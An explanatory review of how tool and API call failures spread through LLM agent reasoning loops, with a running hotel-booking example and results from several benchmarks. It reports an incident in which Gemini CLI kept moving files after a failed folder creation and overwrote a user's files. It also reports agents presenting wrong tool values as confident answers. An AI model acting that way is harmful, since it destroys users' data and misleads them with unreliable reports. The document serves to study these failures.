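# Reliability of tool and API calls inside LLM reasoning loops: how errors spread, how they are prevented and how models recover

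## What happens when a model calls a tool while it is reasoning?

A large language model produces text one piece at a time, each piece depending on the text before it. On its own, it can't look up today's exchange rate or access a hotel's booking system, and it makes mistakes in long calculations. Developers therefore connect models to tools such as code interpreters, search engines, databases and other web services. A tool call is a structured request that the model writes and outside software executes. The tool result is the text or data that comes back. The software adds this result to the model's context, which is the text the model uses to produce the next piece. Tool-integrated reasoning means solving a problem by alternating reasoning text, tool calls and tool results. People usually call a system that works this way an agent.

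Tools fail, like any other software. A service goes down, a request has a misspelt field, or a database holds a wrong number. In an ordinary program, a programmer has decided in advance how to handle most of these cases. In a reasoning loop, the failure reaches the model as more text, which the model has to interpret. It then writes everything that follows with that text in its context.

### The loop

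OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* divides the procedure into five steps. The application sends the model a question and a list of tools. The model replies with a call, which contains a tool's name and arguments, and stops. The application, not the model, runs the matching code. It then sends a second request that includes the result, and the model either answers or writes another call, which repeats the cycle. Each entry in the list of tools has a name, a description and a schema that formally specifies the arguments the tool accepts and their types.

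The second request has to contain the tool definitions, the original question, the call and the result. With reasoning models, the developer must also send back the reasoning that came with the call.

For example, a user asks an agent to book two nights at a particular Japanese hotel if the total is under €300. The agent reasons that it needs the price, calls the hotel's price service and gets ¥21,000 a night. It then calls an exchange-rate service and gets €0.00625 per yen. It writes a one-line program, 2 × 21,000 × 0.00625, and sends it to a code interpreter, which returns 262.5. Since €262.50 is under the limit, the agent calls the booking service, receives a confirmation and tells the user. Each of the four calls depends on what came before it.

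Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *PruneTIR*, give a compact notation for this. Call the user's question *q*. At turn *k* the model writes some reasoning *rₖ* and a call *cₖ*, and the tool returns a result *oₖ* (the letters here are a little simpler than theirs). The record of all turns so far is the trajectory, a sequence of triples:

τₖ = (r₀, c₀, o₀), (r₁, c₁, o₁), …, (rₖ, cₖ, oₖ)

With M for the model, T for the tool and ⊕ for joining pieces of text end to end, each turn works like this:

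(rₖ, cₖ) = M(q ⊕ τₖ₋₁)

oₖ = T(cₖ)

τₖ = τₖ₋₁ ⊕ (rₖ, cₖ, oₖ)

The process runs until the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit on the number of turns.

The model's input is the question plus the whole earlier trajectory, so a wrong number from turn 1 is still there at turn 3, with nothing to mark it as wrong. The tool receives only the call, so the code interpreter has no information about the hotel or the two nights the user wants. If the program computes the wrong quantity, the interpreter will still run it correctly and return a result that doesn't answer the user's question.

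The notation also treats a result as depending only on the call, but the same call to the rate service may fail now and work ten seconds later, and a call to the booking service changes the state of the world. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) therefore describe a call by its action, its response, and the state of the world before and after it. They call a tool atomic if its response always accurately reflects what changed, which isn't true of many real services.

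### Where faults enter

A fault can occur in the model's choice of tool or arguments, in the tool itself, in the connection between the model and the tool (the transport), or in the model's reading of the result.

ToolScan, a 2024 study by Kokane and colleagues that *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) summarises, sorts the model's own mistakes into seven types: too few calls, wrong argument values, wrong argument names, wrong argument types, redundant repeated calls, invented function names and badly formatted output. Some are easy to catch. If a tool takes a number and the model sends a word, software can reject the call before it runs. Wrong values are harder to catch. *ToolMATH* (2026), a benchmark of long chains of tool use, has a separate label for calls whose arguments have valid types but incorrect or irrelevant values, such as a wrong constant or a mismatched intermediate figure.

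The hotel agent can make this sort of mistake when it writes its program. Suppose it forgets to multiply by two nights. The program is still valid, so it runs without an error and returns €131.25. The agent quotes the user the wrong price, but it is still right to book because the true total happens to be under the limit too. If the room were ¥30,000 a night, the same mistake would give €187.50, and the agent would book a stay that actually costs €375, which is over the limit.

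The tool itself can also fail. The rate service might return error 503, the standard web code for a service that is temporarily unavailable, or it might return 0.0625, with the decimal point one place off. In the second case, the agent reasons correctly from the wrong rate, gets €2,625 and refuses to book a stay that the user could afford.

Faults in the transport can occur even when the agent and the tool are both working properly. Suppose the booking service records the booking, but its reply gets lost. After some seconds the agent's software reports a timeout. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues explain this by separating the response channel, which is what the agent receives, from the effect channel, which is what happened on the server. An agent that treats a missing reply as a failed booking will book again, and the user will have two rooms.

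The paper lists three other ways the channels can disagree. An update may have gone through but not show up yet when the agent checks for it. A compound action may finish only in part while the service reports success. Another user or program may have changed the record since the agent last looked at it, so a call based on the old record fails.

In the last step, the model reads the result. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested this with 750 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate that required a tool, plus 250 that did not. In the tasks that required one, the tool returned a value chosen to contradict what a model would probably remember, so the final answer showed whether the model had used the tool's result or its memory. A rule-based classifier and two language-model judges labelled each response by majority vote. Grok-4.3, the best of the 19 models, called the tool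 and used its result properly in 86.33% of the tasks.

| What went wrong, as a share of the 750 tasks | Lowest of 19 models | Highest of 19 models |
|---|---|---|
| No valid call at all | 11.80% | 28.53% |
| Tool called, result ignored | 0.67% | 30.43% |
| Tool called, invented details added to the result | 0.13% | 2.42% |

Most of these models use a tool's result once they have it. The high figure for ignored results comes from one small model, Llama-3.1-8B. The rate was 11.17% for Llama-3.1-70B and below 6% for each of the other 17 models. For every model except Llama-3.1-8B, the most common failure was skipping the call. The two Llama models also called tools in 78% and 98% of the tasks that needed none, while no other model did so in more than 2%.

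Whether a model should override a tool depends on whether the tool's result is correct. Soni's test is designed so that the tool is always right, so a model that overrides it is always wrong. But if the rate service has wrongly returned 0.0625, a model that relied on its own rough memory of the yen's value would serve the user better.

### Kinds of failure, and what to do about each

Knowing where a fault came from helps the engineer who has to fix it, but an agent in the middle of a task more urgently needs to know whether anything has gone wrong and whether trying again would help. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses these two questions to sort faults into four types, and bases its benchmark, ToolMaze, on them.

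One way to divide failures is by how they appear. An explicit failure appears as an error code, a timeout or a traceback (the report a program prints when it crashes). An implicit, or silent, failure is a result in the expected format whose content is wrong. The implicit failures in ToolMaze include physically impossible values, replies unrelated to the request, and data that contradict themselves or known facts.

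Failures also differ in how long they last. A transient failure clears when the agent repeats the call, while a permanent one does not. In ToolMaze, a transient fault affects only the first call to the tool, and a permanent fault lasts for the rest of the task. The agent should retry after a transient fault. If the fault is permanent, it should find another tool that does the same job or, if there is none, stop and report the problem.

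Error codes give a fair indication of whether a failure is transient or permanent. Zhu and colleagues count 503 (service unavailable), 504 (gateway timeout) and 429 (too many requests) as transient, and 403 (forbidden), 404 (not found) and 410 (gone) as permanent. Implicit failures give no such indication. An incorrect rate of 0.0625 might come from a momentary glitch or from a typing error that will stay in the database for a month, and the number looks the same either way.

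The division has one gap that matters in practice. Its faults all lie in the tool, whereas a great many errors come from a bad call that the agent could simply correct. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, sort errors by the action that should follow:

| Kind of error | Example | Correct next action |
|---|---|---|
| Transient | A dropped connection, or error 503 | Repeat the same call |
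| Fixable | A message that a required field must not be empty | Change the call as the message indicates and send it again |
| Unrecoverable | Error 403, because the agent lacks permission | Stop and tell the user |
| Ambiguous | A missing file, or a program that exits with an error status | Depends on the context |

The two schemes only partly overlap. A fixable error counts as permanent in the two-by-two scheme because resending the same faulty call never helps, but it's often the easiest kind to correct. Woo and colleagues' unrecoverable errors are also permanent, though Zhu and colleagues would want the agent to look for a substitute tool before giving up. Because the four kinds are defined by what an error message contains, they apply only to explicit failures, so the table has no row for the wrong exchange rate.

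The lost booking reply is hard to handle under both schemes. A timeout looks transient, and the action for a transient error is to repeat the call. That is harmless if the call is idempotent, meaning that it has the same effect whether the agent makes it once or several times, as when it looks up a rate. A booking is normally not idempotent, because it has a side effect (a lasting change in the world), and a second call may create a second booking. Woo and colleagues also note that repeating a call is right only where it is safe, and that a timeout alone does not prove that the operation failed.

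### Error flags

Software that passes tool results to a model can usually mark the ones that failed. Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude, *Handle tool calls*, describes an optional field named is_error. If a weather service is down, the developer's code returns the error text and sets the field to true. It does the same if the model left out a required argument, and according to Anthropic, Claude will then try two or three corrected calls before it apologises to the user. AWS's *ToolResultBlock*, for Amazon's Bedrock service, has an optional status of "success" or "error", which only some models support. According to OpenAI's guide, the developer chooses the format of a result (structured data, an error code, plain text) and the model interprets it.

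The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard that lets any agent use any compatible tool, has the most elaborate rules. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits. The current specification, in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), separates protocol errors from tool execution errors. Protocol errors concern the request itself, such as a call to a tool that does not exist. Tool execution errors cover failures of the underlying service, invalid input and broken business rules, and are returned inside an ordinary result with the field isError set to true.

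The type of error determines what the model sees. Under the specification, the agent's software *should* pass execution errors to the model and *may* pass on protocol errors, which models are less likely to be able to fix. The developer documentation in Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, however, describes a protocol error as something "the model never sees". Invalid arguments counted as protocol errors until a Model Context Protocol proposal reclassified them as execution errors. This makes sense because a model can correct a badly written date if it is told about the mistake.

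Even then, the error message has to give the model something to try next. The documentation's example is a tool that fetches notes. When the model requests a note called "drafts", which does not exist, the error message includes the name of the only note that does, "welcome". With only "not found", the model would have to guess another name. Woo and colleagues found that where the software places such a message in the conversation also affects what the model does.

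A flag of this kind has only two values, so it can't distinguish a transient error from a fixable or an unrecoverable one, and it depends on some piece of software detecting the failure. It works as intended for the hotel agent's 503. The rate of 0.0625, however, arrives with isError set to false because the rate service detected no error. MCP also lets a tool publish a schema for its output, and the agent's software should check each result against it, but 0.0625 is a valid number and passes. The program that left out the second night also runs without an error being flagged. When the booking reply is lost, the agent's own software has to raise the flag because no answer came from the server, and the agent then reads "error" even though the hotel is holding a room in the user's name.

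## How does one bad tool result affect the steps that follow?

When the exchange-rate service returns €0.0625 per yen instead of €0.00625, the error spreads because the hotel agent uses a value from one result as an argument in a later call. Every price it converts from yen to euros is ten times too large, including the €2,625 total for the hotel. Each call still has a valid form, so no later tool reports a problem.

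The wrong total then changes which calls the agent makes. Because the total is over the €300 limit, the agent drops the hotel and looks for a cheaper one. If it converts the user's budget at the same wrong rate, it gets ¥2,400 a night instead of ¥24,000 and searches for rooms at a price that hardly any hotel in Japan charges.

Whether a wrong value changes a decision depends on how close the decision was. If the rate were 10% too high, the total would be €288.75, so the agent would quote a price that was slightly too high but still make the right booking. If the rate were 15% too high, the total would be just over €300 and the agent would refuse to book.

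Failed calls can also do harm even when the agent never uses a bad value. Suppose the agent misspells the currency code four times, gets an error each time, and then gets the correct rate on the fifth attempt. The four failures remain in its context for every later step. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes an effect of this kind, called self-conditioning, in which a model's own past mistakes make further mistakes more likely. Asking the model to check its own work did not fully remove the effect.

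The models in that study had the simple tasks of looking up numbers in a dictionary and keeping a running sum. According to the summary in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), self-conditioning did not depend on model size, but it disappeared when the models reasoned at length before answering. Self-conditioning is therefore less certain than the other two mechanisms in current reasoning models, at least on easy steps.

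### The arithmetic of a chain

The simplest way to estimate the total risk is to treat the calls as independent. If a task needs *n* calls and each succeeds with probability *p*, the probability that all of them succeed is pⁿ. With 20 calls at 98% reliability, this is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so about a third of runs contain at least one bad call.

Suppose the agent recovers from a share *r* of its failures. Each step then succeeds with probability p + (1 − p)r. If p is 98% and the agent recovers from half of its failures, each step succeeds with probability 99%, and the whole 20-step chain succeeds with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

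Calls to the same service tend to fail together, so their failures aren't independent. If a service is completely down 2% of the time and works perfectly otherwise, its average reliability is 98%, and close to 98% of short 20-call runs will finish without a fault. If each call failed independently 2% of the time, only about 67% of those runs would.

Earlier mistakes also affect later calls. The probability that every call succeeds is p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, where each factor is the chance that a call succeeds *given that all the earlier ones did*. But a success rate averaged over ordinary runs includes calls the agent made after a mistake. If those calls fail more often, the average understates how reliable the agent is before its first mistake.

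The 82% figure is probably too optimistic for a different reason. The calculation counts a recovered failure as if it had never happened, but the failed attempts stay in the context and may have had side effects. It also uses one recovery rate for every failure, although agents recover from some kinds of failure much more often than from others.

### Separating earlier mistakes from length

Long runs may go wrong partly because of their length, since the model has more text to keep track of even if every turn is correct. In a test in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Gemma 3 12B kept working correctly for longer when it could see only its most recent turns. But removing old turns removes mistakes as well as text, so this test alone can't show whether the earlier mistakes or the amount of text caused the failures.

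Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, separated the two by scoring calls under two conditions. In one, the model saw a clean history, in which all the earlier calls and results were correct. In the other, it saw the history it had produced itself, including any mistakes. If *p* is the share of correct calls with a clean history and *g* is the share with the model's own history, the loss from propagation is:

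L = 1 − g/p

A model that gets 60% of its calls right with a clean history and 30% with its own history has a loss of 0.5, because its earlier mistakes halve its accuracy.

The tasks are artificial, which lets the researchers know the correct call at every step. Each tool takes a number *x* and returns (a·x + b) mod M, and the model never sees the constants *a* and *b*. It has to pass each result on to another tool, and whether the number is odd or even determines which tool comes next. One wrong choice therefore produces a wrong number, which may then lead to another wrong choice. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the most data:

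| Calls in the task | Correct with a clean history | Correct with its own history | Loss from propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 0 |
| 2 | 69.2% | 59.2% | 0.145 |
| 4 | 60.0% | 36.5% | 0.391 |
| 6 | 57.2% | 17.9% | 0.686 |
| 8 | 54.3% | 17.4% | 0.680 |

This model did somewhat worse on longer tasks even with a clean history, but its own mistakes hurt it far more. Another small model, allam-2-7b, had almost the same loss at six calls (0.684). Stronger models made too few mistakes for errors to spread much, and Qwen3.6-27B made none in 298 steps. Llama-3.3-70B appeared unaffected at four calls only because six of its seven errors came on the last call, with no later calls to affect. At six calls its loss was 0.19, based on just 12 tasks.

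Noorain and colleagues also wanted to estimate how badly a mistake affects the next call (severity) and how often a model gets back on track (recovery). They define severity as 1 minus the ratio of accuracy after a mistake to accuracy before any mistake. Of 869 calls that followed a mistake, none counted as correct, so severity was 1. Of the 580 that were followed by another call, none led back to the correct sequence, so recovery was 0.

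The scoring compared each call with one fixed correct sequence, so any model would have got practically the same two results. Once a model has chosen a wrong tool, the next number in that sequence depends on constants it has never seen, so it can match the number only by luck, with odds of about 1 in 100,000. A model that corrects a fifth of its mistakes would score the same as one that corrects none. A statistical fit hid this problem because it gave severities of 0.92 and 0.73 and passed the usual technical checks, even though the scoring rule had already fixed severity at 1.

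When severity is 1 and recovery is 0, accuracy at any step is the product of the clean accuracies up to that step. The loss of about 0.68 therefore follows from these small models getting only around half of their calls right. It isn't separate evidence that they handle mistakes badly.

To measure that, the researchers rescored the stored answers, counting a call as correct if it was the right next step from the number the model actually had. Severity fell to 0.15 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.32 for allam-2-7b, with wide intervals that exclude zero. So a bad history made the models somewhat worse at following the rule, but most of the loss came from working on the wrong number. The test is easy, since a correct argument only copies a number from the previous turn.

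A hotel agent that correctly multiplies by two nights using a rate of 0.0625 is wrong under the first scoring rule but right under the second. The first rule is closer to what the user cares about, while the second is better for judging the model's reasoning.

### How often agents reuse wrong values

Arguments in real calls are usually names, dates and places. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested how one wrong argument affects the final answer, using simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. In its benchmark, AgentProp-Bench, the same model did the same task twice. In one run, after the model had written the first call, software changed one of the arguments to a wrong but valid value. For example, it changed London to Manchester or moved a date by 180 days. The agent then continued with the result of the altered call.

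Across 1,085 pairs of runs from seven models, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% in the unaltered runs to 74.5% in the altered ones. This average includes many runs with no working call to corrupt. Gemini-2.0-Flash, for example, looked robust because it ran no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs. In the 376 pairs where the altered run made at least one call and all its calls were valid, the share of wrong answers rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. That comparison is less strict because it selects pairs by what happened in the altered run. Still, in the altered runs of this group, agents failed about two-thirds of the tasks they solved without interference.

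In total, 286 tasks went from right to wrong. In 157 of them, the agent never made the call with the correct argument. In 152 of those 157, the model had written the correct argument itself, such as the right city or date, but went on with the result for the wrong one. When the altered call ran without an error, the altered value appeared in 22.1% of the final answers, so much of the damage must have come through the data that the call returned.

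The measured size of the effect depends heavily on how the answers are scored. Gurram's main figures come from a program that checks each run against the correct tool results. A panel of three language-model judges, which compared answers with a short description of the task, found an increase of only 2.5 percentage points on the same pairs. An earlier version of the paper reported a propagation probability of about 0.62. Gurram has withdrawn that figure because one stage of the calculation already required a wrong answer. Noorain and colleagues found much the same problem in their own scoring. The new figures are also limited because the models are fairly old and the software did not show them which arguments each tool expects.

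In *PlanBench-XL*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) corrupted the tools instead of the calls. Their benchmark has 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools, and every task needs at least five different calls. The benchmark can replace a tool that the agent needs with one that returns an error message or one that returns a wrong value, such as a refund status of "tuna", and no error. At least one working route to the answer always remains.

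After a silent failure, agents used the returned value as an argument in a later call in 42.2% of cases, compared with 0% after an explicit error. The rate after silent failures was 55.9% for GPT-5.4 and 75.5% for Llama-3.3-70B. Agents might reuse subtler errors even more often, since a wrong value like "tuna" is easier to spot than a misplaced decimal point.

Some agents kept following the broken route even after an error message, looking for tools that could process the output the failed tool should have produced. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 51.9% to around 30% when only one working route remained, and to 11.36% when that route was the longest one.

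Agents also went off course when no tools were blocked. In 72.4% of GPT-5.4's failures in this ordinary setting, the agent made at least one useful call, then made an unhelpful one and never made progress again. The figure for Gemini-3.5-Flash was 71.3%. The problem is usually the agent's choice of tool, since it had already found one that would have helped before 78% of the unhelpful calls in failed runs. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents rarely recover from such a detour, because the agent got back to useful work in only 3% of the failures. But that figure leaves out agents that recovered and then solved the task, since it counts only failed runs.

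GPT-5.4 reported that it could not find the answer in 77.3% of its failed runs, whereas Llama-3.3-70B gave a wrong value in 81.7% of its failed runs. Gemini-3.5-Flash mostly kept searching without finding anything. A wrong value is the worst of these outcomes for a user, because it looks the same as a correct answer.

### Call errors and failed tasks

The cause of a failure is harder to establish in ordinary runs than in runs where researchers inject a fault. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 108 tasks in 32 applications, including email, calendars, online shops and databases. Models whose calls failed more often did not have significantly lower overall success rates. But most models succeeded less often in their runs with call errors than in their runs without them, and the difference was largest for GPT-5.

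Both results can be true. A model that tries more things will get more errors, and as Li and colleagues point out, it may learn how a tool works from the error messages. Within a single model, difficult tasks probably explain part of the link between errors and failure. They take more calls, so there are more chances for an error, and they also fail for reasons unrelated to any call. Runs with errors would then succeed less often even if the errors did no harm. Ruling this out requires comparing the same model on the same task with and without the error, as Gurram did.

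Successful runs often contain mistakes too. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied debates between several models and found at least one error in 91.2% of the successful ones. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, but failures to correct an error were much more common in the failed ones. *SSCBench* (2026) also notes, in its review of work on faulty tools and planted instructions, that a fault can spread without making the task fail. This happened when the hotel agent forgot the second night but still made the right booking.

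### When an explicit error becomes a silent one

In a larger system, an explicit error can become silent as it passes through later steps. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 incidents over about eight weeks in a personal-assistant system that runs around 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to its owner. In each incident, something failed while the automatic checks reported no problem.

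One nightly job used a language model to extract points of interest from about 290 notes and then look for themes across them. A malformed character in the source material cut a request short, and the software explicitly reported the failure with error 400, the standard code for a bad request. But the script wrote its log messages to the same output as its data, so the error text was cached in place of the extracted points. In the next step, a model was given these error messages and wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models). The system sent this analysis to the owner in a routine digest.

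The most important repair was a small change that sends the script's log messages to a separate output. Wu argues that fixing only the malformed character would have achieved little, because there will always be another one. The bugs that came back during the study were those whose first repair dealt only with the original trigger.

In another incident, the system stored an automatic alert in the chat history as if it were an ordinary message. Thirty-six minutes later the owner asked an unrelated question, and the model replied with instructions for changing the computer's security settings. The model treated the alert in its context as part of the conversation, so the error spread without the agent passing a wrong value from one call to the next.

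These failures went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days. The system had 4,286 unit tests (automatic checks of individual pieces of code), but Wu estimates that a person reading the output caught about 70% of the failures. That percentage may not hold for other systems. This one had a single, unusually attentive owner, who also classified the incidents with the help of an AI model. The study could also include only failures that someone eventually found.

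### The Gemini CLI case

An agent that doesn't notice that a call failed can do permanent damage if its next calls have side effects. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* describes a July 2025 case involving Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. According to Slashdot, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked it to move files from some coding experiments into a new folder. By Gupta's account, the command to create the folder failed, and the agent continued as if the folder existed.

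According to a report in the AI Incident Database, when the destination folder doesn't exist, the Windows move command renames the file to the folder's name. The agent moved the files one at a time, so each took the same name and overwrote the one before it, until only the last file was left. When Gupta asked for the files back, the agent looked for them in the folder it had never created. Listing that folder before the first move would have exposed the mistake while every file still existed.

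## Which tool failures do models notice, and which do they accept?

An agent has to notice a failure before it can retry the call, switch to another tool or stop. Agents usually react to an error message, but they often use a wrong value if the tool returns it in the normal format.

### The gap between explicit and implicit failures

ToolMaze, the benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, measures this difference directly. It has 270 simulated tools, modelled on real services for travel, finance, shopping, office work and home devices. Each tool looks up its answers in a fixed table, so any unexpected result comes from a fault the researchers inserted.

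The benchmark has 400 base tasks, 100 at each of four levels of complexity. At the first level, a task is a single chain of five to seven calls, and no tool has a substitute. At the second, the agent can replace one step with another tool or a short series of tools. At the third, it can replace one series of tools with another. The fourth level combines several such choices in tasks of 8 to 15 calls. Each task runs once without a fault and once with each of the four kinds of fault (explicit or implicit, and transient or permanent), which makes 2,000 instances.

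The faults occur at fixed points, and every model gets the same faulty response. If several tools could do a step, the fault occurs in whichever one the agent tries first, so an agent can't avoid it by luck.

Zhu and colleagues report three measures. The success rate is the share of all runs that complete the task. When a permanent fault leaves no working route, as at the first level, success means stopping and reporting the problem. The recovery rate covers only the runs that reached the fault:

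recovery rate = runs that handled the fault correctly ÷ runs that met the fault

The recovery cost measures wasted calls. If the agent makes *c* calls between the first faulty result and the end of the task, and the minimum possible was *c\**, the cost of a successful run is:

cost = 1 − c\* / max(c, c\*)

An agent that makes five calls where four would do has a cost of 0.2. A failed run has a cost of 1.

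Average cost is a poor way to compare models because runs that never reach the fault count as zero. With implicit transient faults and no warning, Qwen3.5-397B succeeded in only 3.25% of runs but had an average cost of 0.67. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded slightly more often and had an average cost of 0.91. Qwen's average is lower because many of its runs went wrong before reaching the faulty tool.

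The researchers tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, in a paper from June 2026. Each model ran with a standard prompt and with one that warned it that tools might fail and told it how to respond. These are the average recovery rates with the warning:

| | Explicit fault | Implicit fault |
|---|---|---|
| Transient | 81.4% | 27.7% |
| Permanent | 38.1% | 17.6% |

The recovery rate is 53.8 percentage points lower for implicit faults than for explicit ones when the fault is transient, and 20.5 points lower when it is permanent. The gap is smaller for permanent faults only because agents also handle the explicit ones badly, since these require them to find another approach or give up at the right moment.

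Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest success rate of the nine models on tasks without faults, and it lost most of it when a tool returned bad data:

| Fault | Success, standard prompt | Success, with warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.00% | not applicable |
| Explicit, transient | 49.00% | 75.50% |
| Explicit, permanent | 27.00% | 39.50% |
| Implicit, transient | 5.75% | 27.75% |
| Implicit, permanent | 6.00% | 25.25% |

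An implicit transient fault disappears if the agent repeats the call, but with the standard prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only about one task in 17. The warning almost removed the harm from explicit transient faults but left most of the harm from implicit ones. Its effect varied a lot between models. Under implicit transient faults, it raised Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview from 6.75% to 43.25%, while MiniMax-M2.7 stayed at about 9%.

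The warning appeared only in runs that had a fault, so these results can't show how often it would lead a model to reject a correct result. This matters because a developer doesn't know in advance which calls will fail.

The implicit faults in ToolMaze are also fairly easy to notice. Zhu and colleagues had a language model write them and instructed it to make every fault detectable by common sense alone. Typical examples are a price of −$50, a record updated before its creation date, and a Tokyo forecast in reply to a question about Beijing. The gap could well be wider for subtler errors, such as the misplaced decimal point in the hotel agent's exchange rate.

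A low recovery rate doesn't prove that the model noticed nothing. In one published example, a date-conversion tool kept returning corrupt data. The model recognised the corruption but called the next tool anyway, which counts as a failure. Both prompts also barred the models from replacing a tool result with their own knowledge. That may have made some of them less likely to question a result, although they could have called the tool again.

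### Does recovery improve with model size?

Zhu and colleagues also compared recovery with model size across the six open-weight models they tested. Fitting a straight line to each measure against the logarithm of the parameter count, they found that success on fault-free tasks rose by 17.85 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters, while the recovery rate rose by only 4.88. They conclude that recovery is a separate ability that doesn't come automatically with larger models.

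The conclusion may be right, but six models are weak evidence for it. The three Qwen models range from 27 billion to 397 billion parameters, and all three completed about 42% of the fault-free tasks. So the upward slope depends on differences between the Qwen models and those from other developers, which differ in training as well as size. A better test would compare models of several sizes from one family, all trained the same way.

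### Noticing an error and diagnosing it

An agent can see an error message and still do the wrong thing next. Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function Calling*, tested 12 models on ToolBench-X, a benchmark of 1,106 tasks in which something goes wrong but at least one route to the right answer remains. It has five types of hazard. The last column gives the average share of tasks that the 12 models answered correctly:

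| Hazard | What happens | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Output drift | The right value comes back in an unexpected form, such as with added units or inside another field | 58.1% |
| Specification drift | The tool no longer matches its documentation, for example because a field has a new name | 42.3% |
| Execution failure | The tool times out, loses its connection or crashes | 32.6% |
| Cross-source conflict | Several tools give incomplete or contradictory evidence | 31.9% |
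| Invocation error | The agent picks the right tool, but software in between drops or alters the arguments | 26.0% |

The best model overall, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, got 51.3% of the tasks right. GPT-5.4 got 45.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 41.0%.

The models did worse on execution failures, which are mostly explicit, than on output drift, which may produce no error message. This seems to conflict with ToolMaze, but the two benchmarks measure different things. ToolBench-X scores the final answer, so an agent may notice a timeout and still fail because it can't get the missing data. Output drift leaves the right value in the result, so the agent only has to read it correctly. The hazards also occur in different tasks, some of which may be harder than others, so the percentages don't isolate the effect of each hazard.

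To find out what the agents lacked, Tian and colleagues took 200 of the tasks and gave five models a second chance at the ones they had failed. In one condition, the models got ten more rounds and no other help, and accuracy rose by 3.5 to 11.5 points. In the other, they got a short hint about what was wrong with the tools, and accuracy rose by 25.5 to 35.5 points. GPT-5.4-mini reached 84.0% with the hint and 52.0% with only the extra rounds.

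So most of these agents could fix a problem once they knew what it was. But because the hint told them both that something was wrong and what it was, this experiment can't separate the benefit of noticing a problem from the benefit of diagnosing it.

After a first error, the agents most often called the same tool again, in 44% to 76% of cases depending on the model. This is consistent with a failure to diagnose the error. Models that retried often were among both the best and the worst performers.

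### Plausible wrong values

Most wrong data in the real world is less absurd than a negative price. Yang, Song and colleagues (September 2026) tested more believable errors in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*. They gave 14 models three kinds of tool: web search, a second language model that summarised documents, and a code interpreter for arithmetic. They then changed the relevant part of each result. A search for the German chancellor, for example, would name Olaf Scholz, who had already left office. In the arithmetic problems, the returned number was off by 1% to 100%, sometimes with the wrong sign.

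The researchers measured how often the wrong value ended up in the final answer (adoption). They also measured this separately for questions the model had answered correctly without any tool in at least two of three attempts (override).

| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summaries by a second model | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
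| Code interpreter | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The override rate is the more informative figure, because a wrong value is hard to avoid adopting when the model doesn't know the right one. In more than half of the searches on questions that the models could answer alone, the wrong search result replaced the right answer. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after seeing altered search results.

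Less plausible values did less damage, but agents still accepted some of them. In 12.6% of the search runs, agents adopted an answer to an entirely different question, such as "11" as the name of the German chancellor. When the interpreter's number was off by more than 100%, they used it in 24.5% of runs.

Yang and colleagues repeated the search test on a smaller set of questions with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. Each adopted the plausible wrong answer about half the time, with override rates between 33.3% and 40.0%. Newer and stronger models are therefore somewhat more resistant than the average of the 14 models, but they still often adopt wrong answers.

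The arithmetic test may make the models look slightly worse than they are. The software altered the output of every successful run, so an agent that reran the same program would get a wrong number again. To catch the error, the agent had to trust its own calculation or test the interpreter on a problem with a known answer.

In *ToxicBench*, a data analysis benchmark, agents could usually have caught the false result by checking the data again. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, altered only the first relevant result and left the source table unchanged. In one task, the agent has to find the store with the highest revenue. The table lists Store B with $450,000, but the altered result attributes that amount to Store A. The amount looks plausible, so the agent can find the mistake only by going back to the rows.

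On 34 numerical tasks run in the agent framework LangGraph, all three models tested scored 100% when the tool results were correct. When a result was altered, accuracy fell to 68% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 38% for Qwen3.6-35B and 32% for GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-5.4-mini adopted the wrong answer without checking or commenting on it in 79% of the runs in which it received an altered result, compared with 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

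Success also depended on the kind of error. Averaged over models and frameworks, agents succeeded in 96% of tasks when the tool swapped the meanings of two columns, but in only 50% when it multiplied a total or an average by some factor. The tables had at most 12 rows, so the agents could easily have recalculated the figure.

*When Tools Lie* (2026) found a similar pattern in mathematical agents given one corrupted result per problem. Across 31 problems, accuracy fell most when the agent had no verification step, and a compulsory reflection step made the loss much smaller.

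### The opposite mistake

An agent that always copied the tool's value would do badly on all these tests but very well on ToolFailBench, where the tool is always right. Most models tested on ToolFailBench rarely ignored a result they had received, which fits Yang and colleagues' finding that models mostly follow the tool once they have called it.

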